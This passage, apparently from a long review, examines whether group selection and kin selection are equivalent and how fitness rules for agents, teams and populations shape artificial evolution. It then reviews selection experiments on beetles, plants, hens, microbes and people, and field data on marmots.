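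Arguments of this kind led van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, to reject the equivalence. Birch and Okasha reply that van Veelen and colleagues compared the special version of Hamilton's rule with a general method for group selection, and Kramer and Meunier make the same point. The general version gives the right answer in both populations, but it does so by assigning cooperation a cost of −1 in the population with full groups and +1 in the other, although the actual cost to a cooperator is 1 in both.

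The equivalence therefore holds, but Nowak and colleagues objected in 2011 that costs and benefits defined this way are no longer properties of an individual's behaviour, because they depend on the structure of the whole population. Birch and Okasha accept that this limits the general rule's use for prediction. A behaviour can satisfy the rule while it is rare and violate it once it is common. In some models, raising relatedness also raises the ratio of cost to benefit, which makes cooperation less likely to evolve. Birch and Okasha still think the rule has some explanatory value, because it shows what otherwise different models have in common.

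Van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014) raise two further objections in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*. They accept that some interesting classes of group selection models can be restated in terms of inclusive fitness. In their own set of models, however, inclusive fitness always gives the right prediction only if the definition of relatedness changes continuously with the model's parameters. Every parameter value would then have a different definition, and the word would lose its meaning. They also solve a partial differential equation to find how their population changes over time, and show that inclusive fitness cannot produce this trajectory.

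The general version of Hamilton's rule only partly resolves the objection about definitions. It keeps one definition of relatedness but lets the costs and benefits vary, so the problem moves to those terms. It does not resolve the objection about time, and neither does Price's split into levels, because both add up the change over a single interval. Kramer and Meunier describe a related argument by Simon and colleagues that kin and group selection often match between one group event and the next, but almost never over a long run of splits and extinctions at irregular times. This argument contrasts a complete model of how a population changes with any summary of one step. It is a good reason for modellers to build the complete model, but it does not show that kin selection and group selection are different processes.

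Both sides are still publishing. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) proposes to settle the argument with a set of nested rules, each suited to a different way fitness can depend on behaviour. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends the standard theory against recent proposals to replace inclusive fitness with a "folk" version, which does not subtract the offspring an individual produces because of others' help. Wild and West argue that the folk version cannot predict the direction of selection by itself, and that its apparent successes come from two errors that cancel out.

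### Whether the causes are the same

Two methods can give the same total and still attribute it to different causes. The general version of Hamilton's rule is especially prone to misidentifying causes because it relies on regression. If a gene makes its carriers settle beside neighbours that are already thriving, the regression can wrongly attribute the neighbours' success to the carriers. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) conclude that the method is useless for interpreting evolution because it cannot distinguish correlation from causation. Birch and Okasha agree that the regression coefficients do not always measure causal effects, but think the question of when they do is unsettled. Price's split has a similar weakness, as the example of the fast zebras showed.

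Kramer and Meunier suggest choosing whichever description fits the causes of a particular case. Some genes harm an animal but get into more than their fair share of its eggs or sperm, and selection on these genes is easier to understand as a conflict between levels of selection. Kin selection is the more natural description when two relatives meet briefly and one helps the other, since the pair is not a unit in its own right. Ant and termite colonies, which biologists argue about most, are harder to classify.

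Some of the disagreement is about what "kin" means. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, separates kin selection, a process that depends on shared descent, from Hamilton's rule, a formula that may or may not predict the result. If cooperators end up together for reasons other than ancestry, groups can compete without any kin selection, even if Hamilton's rule predicts the result correctly. Someone who counts every genetic similarity as relatedness would call this kin selection. Weak altruism also complicates the comparison because it can spread in randomly formed groups, where relatedness (*r*) is zero.

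The choice of framework also affects what biologists count as a group adaptation. Kin selection theorists usually reserve the term for groups with no internal conflict, such as groups of clones. Many multilevel theorists also apply it to traits that are a compromise between selection within groups and selection between groups, if selection between groups was stronger.

Biologists can have practical reasons to choose one method over the other. Frank finds it easier to trace several causes through correlations between individuals than through variances between groups. Kramer and Meunier observe that biologists studying kin selection usually look for the behaviour a population will settle on, while those studying multilevel selection usually measure how the behaviour is changing now. A biologist could use both methods on the same animals.

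### Positions among modellers and in textbooks

Martins and Nomura reviewed how 94 modelling studies treat the claim that group selection and kin selection are equivalent. Of these studies, 68 discussed the claim in substance. Thirty-nine took a mixed position or said that it depends on the case, 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but denied that the explanations are, 12 affirmed the equivalence without qualification, and 3 rejected it.

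These figures fit the arguments above better than a picture of two opposed camps would. They are also compatible with Birch and Okasha's impression that most researchers accept the equivalence, since researchers can accept the mathematics and still have doubts about causes. But one author did all the coding, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree, so the counts for "mixed" and "formally equivalent only" may be less reliable than they look. The review also covered only studies that engaged with group or multilevel selection, so it left out many researchers who use kin selection without mentioning groups and who may be more likely to take the equivalence for granted.

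Undergraduate textbooks give a less balanced account. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* (Greene, McPeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed nine textbooks commonly used in the United States, five on evolution and four on animal behaviour. Six of the nine define natural selection as acting on individuals, which rules out group selection by definition. All nine discuss the controversy, in a total of 33 passages. Greene and colleagues classed 67% of these passages as not supporting multilevel selection, 30% as granting it theoretical support and 9% as fully supporting it. (A passage could fall into more than one class.) Of the passages that favoured an explanation based on individual selection, 62% gave no reason.

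Many of the researchers' own projects concern multilevel selection, and they want textbooks to give it more space. Their counts are still informative, because two of them coded the passages independently before resolving their disagreements. About two-thirds of the textbooks' examples of multilevel selection support it. But the books give 76 examples of kin selection and only 42 of multilevel selection, and they often present kin selection as the better explanation. If the two are equivalent, as most researchers believe, evidence for kin selection cannot count against group selection.

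## What is selected when a designer scores agents, teams or whole populations

In artificial evolution, a designer decides separately what the program scores and what it copies, and both decisions affect what evolves. A program can score whole teams but copy single agents, or score single agents and clone the best of them into whole teams.

### Conditions for evolving by selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents' fitness must correlate with their offspring's. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, because the argument works as well for culture as for genes. He also pointed out that "population" can replace "individual" throughout, in which case the conditions describe how one population increases its share of a species.

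Later versions of the heredity condition are looser. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting reproduction. Offspring also don't have to be faithful copies, as long as they resemble their parents more than randomly chosen members of the two generations resemble each other. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection, so the same conditions apply to a computer program that copies agents.

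Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved simulated robots with 256-bit genomes. Each bit had a 5% chance of flipping when the program copied it, so a copy differed from its original in about 13 bits, whereas two random genomes differ in about 128. Hardly any copy was exact, but copies inherited more than enough from their originals for selection to act on.

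A program may copy something other than the thing that succeeds or fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out how the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates the question of what succeeds or fails from the question of what is copied. A replicator is an entity that passes on its structure when it is copied. An interactor is an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that affects which replicators multiply. A deer's genes are replicators, and the deer is an interactor because the whole animal either escapes a predator or dies.

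Lloyd also asks which entity has adaptations and which one benefits from the process. Martins and Nomura point out that these questions can have different answers in the same case. For example, a group can be an interactor without having any adaptations of its own.

### Policies, checkpoints, teams and reward functions

The table applies these distinctions to five things that a designer might hope to evolve.

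| | Does it earn a score by acting? | Does it have offspring that resemble it? | Can it evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saved checkpoint | Only through an agent that runs it | Yes, if the program loads it into new agents | Yes |
| Team redrawn each episode | Yes | No | No |
| Team copied whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward function shared by a team | Only through the agents that learn from it | Yes | Yes |

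In the simplest case, a policy acts and gets a score, and the program copies it if the score is high enough. Learning complicates this because the agent's behaviour changes between rounds of copying. If all agents learned the same behaviour whatever weights they started with, a copy would behave no more like its parent than like any other agent, and selecting the parent would have no lasting effect on behaviour. Population-based training (PBT) helps avoid this because it copies learned weights.

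PBT also has no generations, so counting each policy's copies can be misleading. Godfrey-Smith gives an example in which every individual splits into two, but one type does so faster. All individuals have the same number of offspring, yet the faster type takes over. A policy's fitness in PBT likewise depends on how many copies it produces per unit of training time.

A checkpoint is a file with an agent's weights at one moment. It does nothing until an agent runs it, so any score it has is that agent's score. In Lloyd's terms, the checkpoint is the replicator and the running agent is the interactor. A checkpoint that stays in an archive has no descendants, however high its score. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry describes a similar distinction that Richard Dawkins drew for genes. The DNA in a chicken's egg can have an endless line of descendants, but the DNA in the chicken's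 wing cannot.

A team that the program redraws for each episode acts as a unit, and some teams score higher than others, but a team has no offspring that resemble it. For example, a task might be done best by a team of five with one cleaner and four collectors, in a population where a fifth of the agents are cleaners. If the program draws teams at random, only 41% of them will have exactly one cleaner. This percentage stays the same even if the best team in the last episode had the right mix, because that team's members have gone back into the common pool.

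Giving high-scoring teams more offspring doesn't solve the problem if those offspring are then spread across different teams. In one of Waibel and colleagues' algorithms, the program creates each new robot by picking two teams, with higher-scoring teams more likely to be picked. It takes a random member from each and occasionally recombines their genomes. It does this separately for every place in every new team, so teammates are no more closely related than robots from different teams. The team score affects which genomes spread, but no team is reproduced as a unit.

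Copying whole teams restores heredity. The program can clone one genome into every position, as Waibel and colleagues did in other algorithms, or copy different members together, which can preserve a division of labour. A team with one cleaner and four collectors then produces daughter teams with the same mix, apart from mutations, and successful kinds of team become more common (MLS2).

Biologists distinguish two ways of founding groups, which closely match redrawing and copying. In the migrant-pool model, colonists from all groups mix before founding new ones. In the propagule model, each new group's founders come from a single old group. According to the encyclopedia's earlier version, all models of group selection before 1978 assumed a migrant pool. Slatkin and Wade then showed that the propagule model maintains much more genetic variation between groups and therefore lets group selection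 work under a far wider range of conditions.

Selection can also act on a reward function, a less obvious candidate because it takes no actions in the game. In Wang and colleagues' design, a small neural network converts information about how well each player is doing into an extra reward, from which the players learn. The program keeps a population of these networks and gives all five players in an episode the same one. It scores each network on the players' combined return, then copies and mutates the successful ones.

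The team cannot evolve because its five players separate after the episode, but the network can, because it is used again with other players and builds up its own record. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the standard case of multilevel selection, since the policies are paired with different networks over time.

A designer's description of a system may not match what the system selects. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of coding agents in which the group is "the fundamental unit of evolution". In each round, the program multiplies each agent's success rate by the square root of a measure of how unusual the agent is, and picks the agents with the highest results as parents (two per round in the experiments). The parents pool records of their code changes and of tasks they have failed, and each uses the pool to produce a modified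 version of itself. Every modified agent that works then goes into an archive, from which the program again picks agents one by one.

No group in this system has a score, and nothing keeps the two offspring together after the round, so only the agents evolve under Lewontin's conditions. The group still affects inheritance, because an agent can build on another agent's discoveries, but sharing information within a group is different from selecting between groups.

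### One game under three fitness rules

In the five-player public-goods game with a multiplier of 3, an agent that contributes 1 takes a net loss of 0.4 and raises its team's total by 2. Suppose 1,000 agents play in 200 teams and half the agents cooperate. The table shows what the program records under each fitness rule, using a team with three cooperators as the example.

| | Individual fitness | Team fitness | Whole-population fitness |
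|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of cooperating on an agent's own score | −0.4 | +2 | +2 |
| Score of a cooperator in the example team | 0.8 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Score of a free-rider in the example team | 1.8 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Separate scores per episode | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |

Free-riders spread under individual fitness. Under team fitness, a free-rider gets the same score as its cooperating teammates, so it has no advantage over them, and it scores 2 less than it would have by cooperating.

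Price's division of selection into between-group and within-group terms shows how team scoring differs from group selection in nature. Suppose the program draws teams at random and gives each member its team's average as a score. This average is twice the team's share of cooperators, and the share has a variance of 0.05 across teams, so the between-team term is 2 × 0.05, or +0.10. (These figures are covariances before dividing by average fitness.) Within a team, a cooperator earns 1 less than a free-rider, and the average variance is 0.20, so the within-team term under individual fitness is −0.20. Under individual fitness, the two terms therefore add up to −0.10, and cooperation declines.

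Scoring agents by team fitness switches off selection within teams, so the −0.20 becomes zero while the +0.10 from selection between teams is unchanged. Natural selection has no equivalent of this rule, so selection within groups continues and selection between groups has to outweigh it.

Cooperation spreads under team fitness even if the program redraws the teams every episode. When half the population cooperates, the average cooperator's team has three cooperators, including itself, and scores 6, while the average free-rider's team has two and scores 4. The program therefore copies cooperative policies more often. The policies evolve, while the teams have no offspring and only determine the policies' scores.

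A rising average team score is thus not evidence that teams have acquired adaptations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about peppered moths. Dark moths became more common in response to industrial conditions, but they already existed, and selection built no new structure. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, repeated selection produced new beak shapes. Redrawn teams can become more cooperative as existing cooperative agents become more common, just as dark moths did. But many rounds of selection cannot build up an arrangement that depends on particular members working together if the program keeps separating them.

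Individual fitness also favours cooperation when teammates are clones. If all five members have the same genome, free-riders are teamed only with other free-riders, and a genetic change that makes one member cooperate makes them all cooperate, raising each member's score from 0 to 2. When the chance of reproducing is proportional to the score, as in Waibel and colleagues' main experiments, a cloned genome has the same chance under individual fitness as under team fitness. This need not hold for other selection methods. If only the top scorers are copied, for example, a genome might spread because one clone was lucky. Individual and team fitness also give the same result in genetically mixed teams if the task rewards every member equally.

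### Noise from teammates

Team fitness rewards cooperation, but it also makes an agent's score depend on what its teammates do. When half the population cooperates, each of an agent's four random partners adds either 2 or nothing to the team total. Their combined contribution averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent's own cooperation also adds 2, so in a single episode the noise from its partners is as large as the effect of its own choice.

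Suppose the program compares one cooperator with one free-rider from another team after a single episode. The cooperator scores higher 64% of the time, the free-rider scores higher 14% of the time, and the rest are ties. If the program averages scores over several episodes with new partners each time, the noise falls with the square root of the number of episodes. After ten episodes, the free-rider is ahead only about 1% of the time.

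Larger teams are noisier because they have more partners whose choices vary. If the multiplier stays at 3, an agent's own contribution still adds 2 to the total. The next table gives the signal and the noise for a single episode.

| Team size | Team fitness: signal and noise | Ratio | Individual fitness: signal and noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 and 2 | 1 | −0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 17 | +2 and 4 | 0.5 | −0.82 and 0.35 | 2.3 |
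| 101 | +2 and 10 | 0.2 | −0.97 and 0.15 | 6.5 |

Under team fitness, a team of 101 needs 25 times as many episodes as a team of five to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. Individual fitness is also noisy in small teams, because an agent's payoff depends on how many of its partners contribute. But each partner matters less as the team grows, so individual fitness becomes a clear signal in favour of free-riding. The designer of a large team therefore has to choose between individual fitness, which is precise but rewards free-riding, and team fitness, which rewards contributing but is noisy.

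The same problem affects agents that learn from a shared reward. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, attribute the noise in an agent's learning signal to its own experimentation and to that of the other agents. The noise from the other agents grows in proportion to their number. Yang and Liu measured this in a game where agents spread demand over a set of resources and share the cost of congestion. The variance of the estimate that tells each agent how to change its policy rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500. The noise therefore grew at least in proportion to the number of agents, increasing 640-fold for 300 times as many.

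Designers of language-model systems face a similar choice between noise and bias. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several models propose answers and a router chooses one. Rewarding every model for the chosen answer makes the signal noisy, because each model's reward then depends partly on the others' luck, while rewarding only the chosen model makes it biased.

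Suppose the router picks model 1 with probability 0.8 and model 2 otherwise, and both answers are correct. The system would earn the full reward of 1 without model 1, so model 1 contributes nothing. Rewarding only the chosen model still gives model 1 an average of 0.8, which model 2 would receive if model 1 were absent. Individual fitness in the public-goods game has a similar flaw, because it leaves out an agent's effect on the others.

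Averaging over many episodes reduces noise without introducing this bias, but it takes time. Wang and colleagues keep a running average of returns in which each new episode has a weight of 0.001. If episodes are independent, this is about as noisy as a plain average of 2,000 episodes, which reduces noise by a factor of about 45. For a team of 101, that would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.2 to about 9. An agent can take part in evolution only after 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes.

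Agents keep learning while their scores are averaged over so many episodes. An agent's score therefore partly reflects how it behaved a thousand episodes ago, and the program may fail to select one that has only recently improved. Methods that estimate each agent's own contribution are meant to reduce the noise with less averaging.

### One score for the whole population

When fitness is the whole population's total, a contribution still adds 2 to that total, but all 1,000 agents receive the same score. Agents then differ in behaviour but not in fitness, so one of Lewontin's conditions fails. The program has to copy agents at random, and the share of cooperators drifts with no tendency to rise.

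An agent can still learn from a reward that everyone shares, because it can try different actions in different episodes and compare the rewards that follow. Ben-Gal and Tong rely on the fact that a shared reward, though noisy, on average changes each agent's behavior in the direction that improves the whole system. A shared reward can therefore work in the inner loop, even though it is useless for choosing between agents in the outer loop.

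Selection becomes possible again if several populations compete. For example, the program could run 20 populations of 1,000 agents and copy the populations with the highest totals. A single population can also compete with an earlier version of itself if the program saves a copy and restores it whenever the total falls.

How the program forms the new populations then matters even more than for teams. If it mixes all the agents and divides them at random, the populations are nearly identical. With half the agents cooperating, the share of cooperators typically varies by 22 percentage points between teams of five, but by only 1.6 points between populations of 1,000. The between-group term in Price's split falls from 0.10 to 0.0005, so selection between groups is 200 times weaker.

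Copying whole populations preserves the differences between them, but it also preserves their free-riders. If 60% of agents cooperate in the best population, every copy starts with 60% cooperators. Only mutation or chance can then produce a better population, and the program must run 1,000 agents to score each one. Teams copied whole have the same weakness on a smaller scale, unless all their members are clones.

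## Selection experiments and field measurements on living groups

Biologists can set the fitness rule for living organisms too. In a group selection experiment, they score whole groups, let the best ones found the next generation, and check whether later groups differ from earlier ones. Nobody had yet run such an experiment when critics argued against group selection in the 1960s.

### Beetles, cress and hens

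In 1976 and 1977, Michael Wade published the first selection experiment on living groups. He kept red flour beetles in separate populations and selected populations by the number of beetles in each. In one line the largest populations founded the next round of populations, and in another the smallest did. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, populations averaged 178 beetles in the line selected for large size and 20 in the line selected for small size.

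Cannibalism also became rarer in the large populations and more common in the small ones. A cannibal probably gains an advantage over the other beetles in its group but makes the group smaller, so in the line selected for large size, selection between groups had to overcome selection within them. In the line selected for small size, both probably favoured cannibals, so the gap of 158 beetles is too high an estimate of what group selection can achieve when selection within groups opposes it. Still, as Dimond recounts, D. S. Wilson pointed out that cannibalism is the sort of behaviour that Williams thought biologists could explain without group selection.

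In a 1985 experiment on thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, Wade's student Charles Goodnight applied selection to both populations and individual plants. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005) describes the design. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants. Goodnight chose the three populations with the largest average leaf area, the three with the smallest, or three at random, and each founded three new populations. Within each chosen population, Goodnight bred from the eight plants with the largest leaves, the eight with the smallest, or a random eight. Combining the three rules for populations with the three for plants gave nine treatments.

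Leaf area responded to group selection. Because the experiment included every combination of individual and group selection, Goodnight could measure this effect even where both levels of selection favoured large leaves. Goodnight set the two levels of selection independently, whereas contextual analysis tries to separate their effects by regression. The experiment provides little evidence about altruism, however, because leaf area behaves like an altruistic trait only in the treatments where Goodnight made the two levels oppose each other.

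Group selection has also been used in poultry breeding. Hens in shared cages may peck one another to death, and a breeder who picks the best layers may be picking hens that do well at their cage-mates' expense. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed each father's daughters in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. Yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Goodnight lists this as the first commercial use of group selection in animals.

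The hens are less direct evidence that group selection outperforms individual selection than people often claim. The lecture slides *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits* describe a line selected for the egg numbers of individual hens, but Muir describes an unselected control line kept in single-bird cages. In a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected stock with unselected hens and a commercial strain, housing all three both singly and in cages of 12. Muir's groups were also families, so a kin selection theorist would say that he was selecting hens for how they treat their sisters. Williams excluded families from his claim and could have accepted the result without changing his mind.

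### Why groups responded so strongly

Goodnight reviewed 12 laboratory studies and found that the responses were always larger than the classic models predicted, and often far larger. Wade had suggested two reasons in 1978. The early models assumed a migrant pool, whereas Wade founded each new population in his own experiment from a single old one. They also assumed that each gene has a fixed effect that adds to the effects of other genes. But the size of a beetle population depends partly on how its members affect one another, and selection among individuals acts poorly on such interactions.

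In 1990 Goodnight published a test of this idea, using communities of two flour beetle species. He selected whole communities for high or low values of one of four traits: the population size and emigration rate of each species. All four traits responded. He then took the communities apart to find where the response was located.

| What Goodnight measured | Emigration rates | Population sizes |
|---|---|---|
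| The selected communities, intact | High and low lines differ | High and low lines differ |
| Each selected species on its own | No difference | No difference |
| Each selected species with an unselected strain of the other | High and low lines differ | No difference |

A selected species differed in emigration only when it lived with the other species, but any strain of that species produced the effect. Population size differed only when both species came from the same selected community. Selection among the individuals of one species could not have acted on this combination of genes in two species.

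These results help explain why the experiments worked so well, but they also limit what biologists can conclude about altruism. In the 1960s, modelers asked whether group selection could maintain a trait that selection within groups was removing. In much of the laboratory work, group selection instead acted on variation largely unavailable to individual selection. The experiments are therefore good evidence that groups can respond to selection, but weaker evidence that altruists could persist among free-riders.

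### Experiments with little or no response

Group selection produced a response in 14 of the 16 experiments in Dimond's table, which covers work published up to 2000. The two exceptions were a 1982 study of flour beetles and a 2000 study of a small live-bearing fish. Neither appears in Goodnight's list, and Goodnight wrote that group selection had produced a significant response "without exception". Failed experiments are less likely to be published, but 14 out of 16 is still a strong record for an idea that many biologists had dismissed.

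Dimond explains how the fish experiment may have worked against group selection. In each of its six rounds, three of the five groups survived, so selection was fairly weak. To limit inbreeding, the researchers also used a migrant pool, which removed most of the differences between groups. Bashey and Lively (2009) selected parasitic nematodes for population size and got a response in only one of three source populations. The three populations came from the same stock but had been separated from it for different lengths of time, so they may have started with different amounts of genetic variation.

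Dimond's own experiment used a parasitic wasp whose females lay their eggs in fly pupae. Each vial held five females and ten pupae. Of five vials, the one with the most offspring per host supplied the founders for all the vials of the next generation. After five rounds of selection, the groups were no more productive. The standardised count of offspring per host had gone from 20.7 to 19.1, a difference well within the range expected by chance, though the share of males had increased.

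The same females also laid eggs alone after their time in the group, and that count rose from 131 to 160. In a separate treatment, where Dimond selected females on what they produced alone, the count for females alone rose from 132 to 189. Wasps from the selected groups seem to have become more fertile without becoming more productive in groups. But both treatments involved selection, so some of the increase could be adaptation to the laboratory. Dimond adds that biologists could say group selection acted and failed, if any five wasps in a vial are a group, or that there may have been no group selection, if a group must have some organisation of its own.

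### Free-riders among microbes

Microbes allow a more direct test of free-riding, because researchers can engineer or identify the cheats. In a study published in 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, in a large network of small, separate cultures. Two kinds of virus evolved. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones wherever the two shared bacteria, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a culture to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when migrants could move only to nearby cultures, and rapacious ones did when migrants could arrive from anywhere in the network.

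A likely explanation is that a rapacious strain soon uses up the bacteria around it and, with only short-range migration, cannot reach fresh ones. The 2004 simulation of consumers on a grid relied on the same mechanism. Kerr and colleagues' virus experiment comes closest of these experiments to showing the restraint that Wynne-Edwards proposed, and it shows that the pattern of migration alone can determine whether restraint evolves.

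In 2009 John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler used two engineered strains of *E. coli* to reproduce Simpson's paradox, the same effect as in the example of the two groups of a hundred. One strain released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in every cell nearby, and grew more slowly as a result. The producing strain's share fell in every culture but rose across all the cultures combined, because the cultures that had more of it grew more.

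Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, tested a more extreme case, in which the cooperators die. Their cooperative strain of *E. coli* bursts when it is exposed to an antibiotic and releases an enzyme that breaks the antibiotic down. The cheater strain lacks both the self-destruct mechanism and the enzyme. Laboratory robots carried out most of the following cycle.

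1. Segregation: the robot dilutes a mixture of the two strains so heavily that each small well receives only a cell or two on average, and some wells receive none.
2. Growth: the cells multiply for 48 hours, and the robot then dilutes every culture to the same density.
3. Stress: after a short period of regrowth, the robot adds the antibiotic and leaves the cultures for another 44 hours.
4. Pooling: the robot mixes an equal volume from every culture, and the researchers count the two strains.

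In a well with only cooperators, most cells die, but the enzyme clears the antibiotic and the few survivors regrow. In a well with only cheaters, the antibiotic remains and the population stays tiny. In a mixed well, the cooperators sacrifice themselves and the cheaters recover first and take over. Maynard Smith also assumed that free-riders take over mixed haystacks, but his haystacks of free-riders still produced mice, whereas wells of cheaters produce almost no cells.

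The outcome then depends on how many cells found each well. Suppose that every well with at least one cooperator ends up equally full. It fills with cooperators if it received no cheater, and with cheaters otherwise. The cooperators' share after a round is therefore the chance that a well received no cheater. If cells fall into wells at random, with an average of *λ* per well, and cooperators start with a share *R*, this chance is

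*e*^(−*λ*(1 − *R*))

The table shows the results when half of the cells are cooperators at the start.

| Average founders per well | Empty wells | Only cooperators | Only cheaters | Mixed | Cooperators after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 24% | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| 1.39 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 23% | 23% | 40% | 37% |

Cooperators gain as long as wells with only cooperators outnumber mixed wells, which this formula predicts when there are fewer than 1.39 founders on average. Wen and colleagues put the threshold at about 1.5, and in the experiment cooperators increased below it and decreased above it. They also checked that the cooperators were not losing their self-destruct gene, and the cells kept dying as fast as before over three rounds of antibiotic.

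Rare cooperators do better in this system, whereas in the haystack model they died out. If cooperators start at 10%, the formula predicts that they can increase with up to 2.6 founders per well, because most cheaters land in wells without a cooperator to protect them. This limit is probably too high, since the formula assumes that a single cooperator can rescue any well. In the laboratory, cheaters were fully protected only in mixtures with more than about 30% cooperators. A larger dose of antibiotic also helped cooperators, which then increased even with an average of two founders per well. The cooperators' enzyme cleared the larger dose less effectively in mixed wells, so the cheaters there grew less.

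The haystack model already contained most of the explanation for Wen and colleagues' result, which they present as something that traditional group selection theory could not explain. In that model, altruists that vanish from every mixed group can still spread if one or two founders start each group. The experiment adds a demonstration that real cells cross the predicted threshold, even when the altruistic act is fatal. The cells that die in a well of cooperators benefit their own clones or near-clones, so kin selection describes the result equally well. The experiment does not establish whether any natural bacterium evolved self-destruction this way, although some bacterial films do start from very few cells.

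### People under threat of group extinction

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, tested a form of group selection on 168 students at the University of Valencia. The students played a public-goods game in groups of four, with a multiplier of 2, and each player received 50 units per round. Each unit contributed therefore left the contributor 0.5 units worse off. The students played two blocks of ten rounds, and the treatments differed in what they expected to happen after the first block.

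| Treatment | What happened after ten rounds | Average contribution in the first block |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Play continued | 35% |
| Group comparison | Players learned whether their group was in the bottom third by earnings | 42% |
| Individual extinction | The lowest-earning third of players stopped playing | 36% |
| Group extinction | The lowest-earning third of groups stopped playing | 92% |

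The most informative contrast is between the two extinction treatments. Both removed a third of the players, but contributing made a player more likely to be removed under individual extinction and protected the player's whole group under group extinction. The group comparison also shows that rivalry alone had little effect. Removed players kept receiving their 50 units a round, so they lost only the chance to earn more from cooperation.

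The word "selection" in the title is misleading, however, because nobody reproduced and no strategy passed from one player to another. The students contributed 92% before the experimenters had removed anyone, because they knew the rule in advance. The groups that survived had contributed only slightly more than the groups that did not, and the difference was not statistically significant, so there was almost no difference between groups to select on. In the second block, when the threat was gone, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85% to 28%, and by the last round they no longer differed significantly from those in the other treatments. If selection had spread a lasting disposition to cooperate, contributions should have stayed high. The experiment shows that people respond to a group-level incentive while it lasts, which is closer to learning from a team reward than to evolution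 under a team score.

### Marmots in Colorado

In all these experiments, researchers formed the groups and usually decided which of them would continue. The results show what happens when selection acts on groups, but not how often it does so in nature. Field measurements address that question, but with weaker methods. Bashey and Lively warn that the statistical methods sometimes indicate group selection where there is none and cannot show whether a population will evolve in response. In an experiment, by contrast, the researcher defines each group's fitness and measures the response directly.

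Philson and colleagues used 19 years of observations of yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels that hibernate. From more than 42,000 friendly interactions, such as grooming and play, they reconstructed the social networks of about 180 groups averaging eight animals each. They described each network with four pairs of measures, such as the number of partners an animal has and the share of possible partnerships that exist in its group. They then used contextual analysis to estimate how an animal's own position and its group's structure were related to its survival and, for females, to the number of young.

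Female marmots with fewer direct partners, but shorter social distances to the rest of the group, had more reproductive success. Adult females and yearling males survived hibernation better in groups that would not easily split in two, perhaps because marmots that hibernate together keep one another warm. Adult females also survived it better in groups with fewer trios in which all three animals were partners, and adult males in groups whose members were further apart socially. Neither an individual's social position nor its group's structure had a detectable effect on summer survival, or on the winter survival of yearling females.

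Philson and colleagues measure the strength of selection with gradients, which describe how steeply fitness changes with a trait. The average gradient was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits. They conclude that selection on group structure was "just as strong, if not stronger". The figures support "just as strong" but not "stronger", because the difference of 0.27 is about half its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. The comparison also depends on scale, because the researchers standardised individual traits within each group and group traits across all groups and years. Even so, equal strength would surprise anyone who expected selection on groups to be negligible, including Philson and colleagues, who had predicted that individual selection would be stronger.

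The evidence for each particular effect is less secure. With eight statistical models and several traits in each, some apparent effects will arise by chance, and some of the group effects lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for this. The individual effects appeared in reproduction and the group effects in winter survival, so the data do not show the two levels competing over one component of fitness. The researchers controlled for body mass, group size and elevation, but a good burrow might both keep a group together and help it survive the winter. Philson and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can settle the causes. Most members of a marmot group are relatives, so these results, like those from Muir's hens, don't separate group selection from kin selection.

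The study also doesn't show that the marmots evolved. Earlier work estimated the heritability of social behaviour in this population at 0.11, so only about a tenth of the variation between animals is genetic. Any response to selection would therefore be slow. Selection in opposite directions may slow it further, since females did better when they were socially close to others but also when their groups were less tightly clustered.

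The marmots are a counterexample to Williams's argument about turnover, in which he assumed that groups last much longer than individuals. Marmots that reach adulthood live about four years on average, while births, deaths and departures reorganise their groups every year. An adult therefore belongs to several groups in its life, as an animal in Wilson's trait-group model might. But groups that change this quickly are unlikely to leave daughter groups that resemble them, so the study is evidence for MLS1 but not MLS2.

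## Robots and digital organisms evolved under individual and team selection

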